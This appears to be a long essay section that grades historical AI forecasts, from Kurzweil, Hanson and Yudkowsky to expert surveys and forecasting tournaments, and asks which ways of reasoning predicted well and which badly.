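Some people now want the government to do what the forums predicted. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or could protect it from Chinese spies. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and joint ventures rather than an outright purchase of the labs. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

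Security is the best reason for the government to take over the AI labs. If Christiano is right that China could steal a superintelligence from an American lab, a private lab's lead is worth little. A government can guard buildings and vet staff in ways a company can't. A single project might also have time to be careful, because American labs would no longer be racing one another.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objects that this plan leaves out China's response. China could spot a giant data centre by satellite, whereas the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project through spies. A country that believed its rival was about to gain permanent control over it would have strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, for example with a cyberattack. Shulman and Armstrong's argument implies that this fear would be reasonable.

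In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. A president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the harm follows within the hour. When the head of an AI company releases a model to the public, a step with no nuclear equivalent, any harm comes later, from what millions of users do with it. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person.

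Nationalisation would give those decisions to different people. Its supporters can point out that Amodei, whom nobody elected, tried to limit what the US military could do. Its opponents can reply that those limits included a restriction on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, it would not have needed anyone's permission for that use, and the public might never have heard about the request.

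## Which ways of reasoning predicted well and which badly

Most people on the forums used several kinds of argument. Yudkowsky reasoned from evolution, from single examples such as AlphaGo Zero and from ideas about what intelligence is. Hanson relied on economics but also had high hopes for Cyc. Forecasters today have to choose among the same kinds of argument, so it helps to grade the arguments separately from the people who made them. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed a way to classify AI predictions and tested their methods on five famous ones, including Kurzweil's.

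Each kind of argument produced only a few forecasts that anyone can check, so luck could explain some of the results.

### Extending a measured trend

Moravec and Legg correctly expected AI to improve as computers became more powerful, long before most researchers agreed. Kurzweil applied the same method to almost everything, so his record better shows how widely it works.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and r/Futurology to grade them. Eighteen people signed up and nine followed through, according to the *Assessing Kurzweil* post on methods. Each of the nine graded the statements in a different random order, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A second group graded the predictions separately on the volunteering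 site Youtopia.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, this time with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. For *Futurist predictions* (2022), Luu graded a different set, a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of his accuracy. In the table, both "true" and "weakly true" marks from the volunteers count as right.

| Grader | Predictions | Right |
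|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Statements about 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 predictions from Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009, partly because an error in a growth rate compounds. If someone expects the computing power a dollar buys to double every year, but it grows by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, their forecast will be 19 times too high after ten years and 360 times too high after twenty.

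Kurzweil's worst failure was about medicine. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, at which point the average person's remaining years would stop shrinking. Luu found that the real increase at the time was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people will live. A plain chart of life expectancy since 1950 showed a roughly straight line that was starting to flatten. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

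Computing power was a better trend to extend because an industry was working to continue it and could measure its progress. Even there, Kurzweil paid more attention to the curve than to its causes. Luu recalls that undergraduate classes around 2000 already taught that single processors would soon stop getting faster at the old rate.

The successful predictions about computing power also involved some luck. Chips improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but companies spent so much on them that AI systems got enormous computing power anyway. Nobody could have predicted that spending from chip prices. By contrast, the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. Still, luck is a poor explanation for the success of Moravec and Legg's main claim, which they held for many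 years and which came true for roughly the reason they gave.

### Applying tested economic ideas

Hanson thought people should argue only from ideas that have already made successful predictions, because they can't tell whether a theory really explains the past or they have unconsciously fitted it to the past. For him, that mostly meant economics. 1a3orn was mildly surprised by how well this approach worked.

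Its main success was the forecast that AI designs would converge and that rival projects would benefit from one another's improvements. Hanson could predict this without a theory of how AI would work, because firms copy what sells and save money by using common standards and tools. Carmakers had already done this, and developers of neural networks later did the same.

Economic reasoning failed on ems (emulated human brains), which Hanson thought slightly more likely than AI programs to come first. Economists can work out how a cheap substitute for workers would affect wages. But which technology would arrive first depended on brain scanners and computer science, and economics is little help in predicting progress in those fields.

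1a3orn gave Hanson separate wins for predicting that AI systems could share what they had learned and that improvements would spread between projects. Both predictions depended on designs converging, and he might have lost both if researchers had never found one design that suited text, images and speech. His record here is therefore closer to one good forecast than to two. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* raised the same problem by imagining someone who makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance, one for each consecutive minute, nearly all of which would come true or fail together. Hanson's forecast was still a good one because he correctly explained in advance why it would happen, which someone who is guessing rarely does.

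### Arguing from evolution and brains

Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from biology about how much compute AI would need. Legg and Cannell predicted well by treating the brain as a general learning system and concluding that a large network with a fairly simple learning method might be enough. Yudkowsky concluded from the brain's slow neurons and clumsy design that a good programmer could manage with an old desktop computer, which was a poor forecast, at least of what people would build.

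The human brain shows that a certain amount of matter and energy can produce human intelligence. It doesn't show how much less an ideal design would need, or how much more ordinary engineers will use before they get something to work. Yudkowsky was estimating what an ideal design would need, and he may yet be right. Moravec and Legg were closer to estimating what engineers would use, which matters more for predicting what companies will do.

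The most careful forecast of this kind was a 2020 report by Cotra, who then worked for the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy. As Scott Alexander summarised it in Asterisk, the report assumed that an AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. Training it would take far more, and in 2020 a big enough computer would have cost trillions of dollars. But computers get cheaper every year, and people become willing to spend more on AI. Cotra's estimates of when the price would fall to what somebody would pay averaged 2052.

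Size turned out to matter a great deal for AI, despite the objection, which Alexander mentioned, that the Wright brothers had to understand flight and could not simply build something with a bird's wingspan. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the success of scaling and the AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040.

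Luu had warned that the report's precision was false. Its probability that such AI would arrive ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025, and nobody with deep knowledge of chips had supplied the estimate of that price drop. He was right that the result was sensitive to its assumptions. But he suspected that the hardware assumptions were too generous, which would have made the predicted date too early, whereas that date now looks too late.

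Legg and Cannell may have been lucky, since people who knew the theory of machine learning well had good reason to reject what turned out to be the right answer. Misha Belkin, who studies that theory, commented on Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* that in 2010 the theory seemed to rule out the progress AI has since made by any method then foreseeable.

### Arguing from one precedent

Some forecasters took a single past event and expected AI to go the same way. The most plausible success is Hanson's analogy to Engelbart, whose excellent tools did not make his team radically more productive. Similarly, AI at Anthropic has increased code output much more than the overall pace of progress. But Engelbart lost his funding, whereas Anthropic has had no trouble raising money.

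The clearest failure was reasoning from AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky took its success as a sign that AI could do without accumulated human knowledge, but language models depended on that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero looks like a better precedent now that developers also train models by rewarding success, but it would still have misled anyone trying to predict how developers would first train language models.

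Reasoning from Go alone couldn't show which of its features mattered, and its fixed rules turned out to matter a great deal. Comparing AI with the Manhattan Project had the same weakness, since people who did so expected the government to fund AI as well as want it.

A forecaster can find a precedent for nearly anything, so a precedent that fits may do so by luck. AI Impacts avoided much of this problem by collecting 38 trends and counting the jumps. It found that very large jumps are uncommon, which fits AI's path so far. With 38 cases, one misleading case also matters less.

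### Deducing from the nature of intelligence

Yudkowsky's favourite method was to ask what intelligence is and work out what must follow from the answer. It worked well on Cyc. He reasoned that a program can link words to one another without knowing anything about the things they name.

This way of reasoning worked badly when he predicted how AI's abilities would vary across tasks. He argued that an AI was unlikely to match people at one demanding job unless it could also learn many others. Yet today's agents do some parts of a researcher's job well and others badly.

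Yudkowsky could examine Cyc's design and point out what was missing because Cyc already existed, but he had no design to examine when he thought about AI systems that nobody had built. People who are good at one kind of intellectual work are usually good at others, and it was natural to assume that this was part of what intelligence is.

Even the success may be partly due to the odds, because nearly all attempts to build general AI fail, and someone who bets against any particular one will usually win. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with rash opinions. Luu admired the record but noted that Caplan's approach can never predict a big change until it is almost certain.

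Gwern waited for GPT-3's results before relying on the deduction that predicting text could teach a program to reason.

### How experts and skilled forecasters did

People who know a subject well might not need any of these methods. Luu thought this was the main lesson of his review. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia so that he couldn't choose them to suit his conclusion. Among those who made enough definite predictions to score, Dixon did best, with 10%, while the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu noticed that the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and seldom examined their past mistakes.

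For contrast, Luu added a few people whose predictions he remembered as good. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004. Microsoft's leaders described the coming internet in accurate detail in internal memos from the 1990s, though they gave no dates. Luu acknowledged that choosing these people from memory could have biased the comparison. Good information also didn't always lead to good predictions. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

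AI researchers also know their field deeply, and Grace tested how well they could predict it. In 2016 she emailed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestselling novel. Of those she emailed, 352 (21%) replied.

Alexander graded the answers for Asterisk in 2023. He compared the year by which the researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance with the year it happened, if it had. They had been too early on six and too late on six. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds. They had chosen 2023 as the year when AI would write a good high-school history essay, and Alexander agreed that it did.

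But Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and the group that answered predicted very badly. Nine milestones came earlier than the group expected, and it had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. It didn't expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the group had expected to take four to ten years.

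Alexander suspected that both groups had answered mostly by feel. Whatever the year, a researcher might say three years for something that sounds easy, five to ten for something harder and fifty for something very hard. The answers given in 2016 for "harder" milestones looked brilliant because AI happened to reach many of them about six years later, but the same answers looked foolish when researchers gave them in 2022. As evidence, the typical predicted date moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved six years if people had always named the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The first group was therefore partly lucky in when Grace asked.

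Events since 2023 have also counted against the first group's forecasts. The group gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, but Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis forty years before that date.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had known answers. On both the Mathematical Olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

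The experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts expected a kilogram to cost $3.50 in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

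Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explained that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. The result isn't strong evidence that extending trends works for AI in particular. It does show that a forecaster with a more complicated argument should first check whether it predicts better than extending the trend.

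The median of all the participants' answers was much more accurate than a typical participant's answer, though it did not clearly beat the trend either. In forum debates, by contrast, readers usually chose one side, such as Yudkowsky's or Hanson's, and hardly anyone averaged the two.

### Forecasts nobody can score

Most of what people wrote on the forums is too vague for any of these tests. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by 1a3orn, gives an example from the debate over how many insights AI still needed. Yudkowsky's "about ten" could mean that progress would come from a few great discoveries, in which case 1a3orn thought Hanson had done better. It could also mean that the finished AI would have a simple design, which would favour Yudkowsky. The first could be true without the second, just as steering a rocket depends on only a few principles although rockets are complicated machines. Neither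 man said clearly which he meant, so supporters of both can claim that events proved them right.

Professional futurists have the same habit. Luu skipped many of Kaku's predictions because Kaku said only that something "may" happen, which is true whatever happens. He could not score *Megatrends* author John Naisbitt at all, though Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than most of the others'.

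Even fairly definite predictions can be hard to score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions, so Kurzweil got one right for saying that local roads would stay mostly conventional. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought they should have counted as one ambitious prediction that failed.

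The share of predictions counted as true also depends on how the marks are combined. In Armstrong's second exercise, 12% of all the marks were "true". Luu objected that this isn't the same as 12% of the predictions being true. When he averaged the same marks for each statement, only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Averaging is a harsh test, though, because a statement that eight graders mark "true" and two mark "false" averages only "weakly true".

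Reviewers have not agreed on what counts as a good score. Armstrong considered 30% well above chance, since Kurzweil's predictions were specific and most random guesses about the future would be wrong. Luu gave Kurzweil less credit because many of his correct predictions were dull, such as that the economy would not collapse. Holden Karnofsky reviewed several futurists' records on his blog, Cold Takes, and admitted there was no clear numerical standard for calling a record "fine".

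1a3orn advised readers to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without naming specific predictions. Following this advice would rule out much of what people have said since 2020 about who won the old debates. But demanding precision favors predictions about the near future and narrow topics, because those are easiest to make precise. Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to settle how AI would transform the world, and the only definite question they could find to disagree on was about a school mathematics contest.

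### Right about the importance of AI

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, has made the best case for trusting these communities anyway. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists and was dismayed that so many of them wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox criticising them for being distracted from poverty and animal welfare by a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says his criticism was a serious mistake.

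Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, and he now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. Some of the people he met at the conference committed their careers to AI. Chris Olah, for example, helped found Anthropic and the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Matthews therefore trusts this community much more than he did.

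He credits the community's members only with taking the possibility seriously, not with any particular theory, since they disagreed with one another then and still do. He also says the Extropians' speculation often went badly wrong. He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk.

In 2015 many people on LessWrong thought AI might become one of the world's main political and economic concerns within ten years. Most well-informed people did not expect this, but the claim has held up well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a thoughtful outsider, said on a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. He later explained his mistake in *On being wrong about AI*. He thought he was being humble, but he had asked for proof only from people who expected dramatic change and never from those who expected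 things to stay the same.

Two things weaken the evidence. First, Matthews admits he doesn't remember everyone he talked to at the conference, and the people he names later became prominent. Second, the same circles also expected great things from nanotechnology, cryonics and brain emulations ("ems"). Few of their critics were right about any of these technologies, but a group that takes four or five strange technologies seriously has a fair chance of being right about one.

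People could also be right that AI would matter and wrong about how it would arrive. Yudkowsky and Hanson both correctly expected machine intelligence to be enormously important, but Yudkowsky expected the crucial discoveries to come from a small team that needed little compute, and Hanson expected brain emulations, or ems. One of Aaronson's readers wrote that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. *Futurism's Track Record*, which relies on impressions rather than a systematic survey, describes a similar pattern in older predictions. It says futurists were much better than respectable opinion at seeing what technology would make possible, but often expected it too soon and were poor at predicting its effects on society.

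Matthews also points to more recent successes. Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much companies would earn. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews reports that the real figure is heading for $650–700 billion. These forecasts were made when language models already existed and there were several years of data to extend, so they are little evidence for or against the theories of 2008. The tournament also found no link between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so a good forecast of next year's investment is weak support for the same person's estimate of the chance of disaster.

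In 2015, Matthews would have dismissed one of the community's wilder predictions, that the economy will grow by 30% a year. He still thinks this is unlikely, but now he wants to hear the argument for it.
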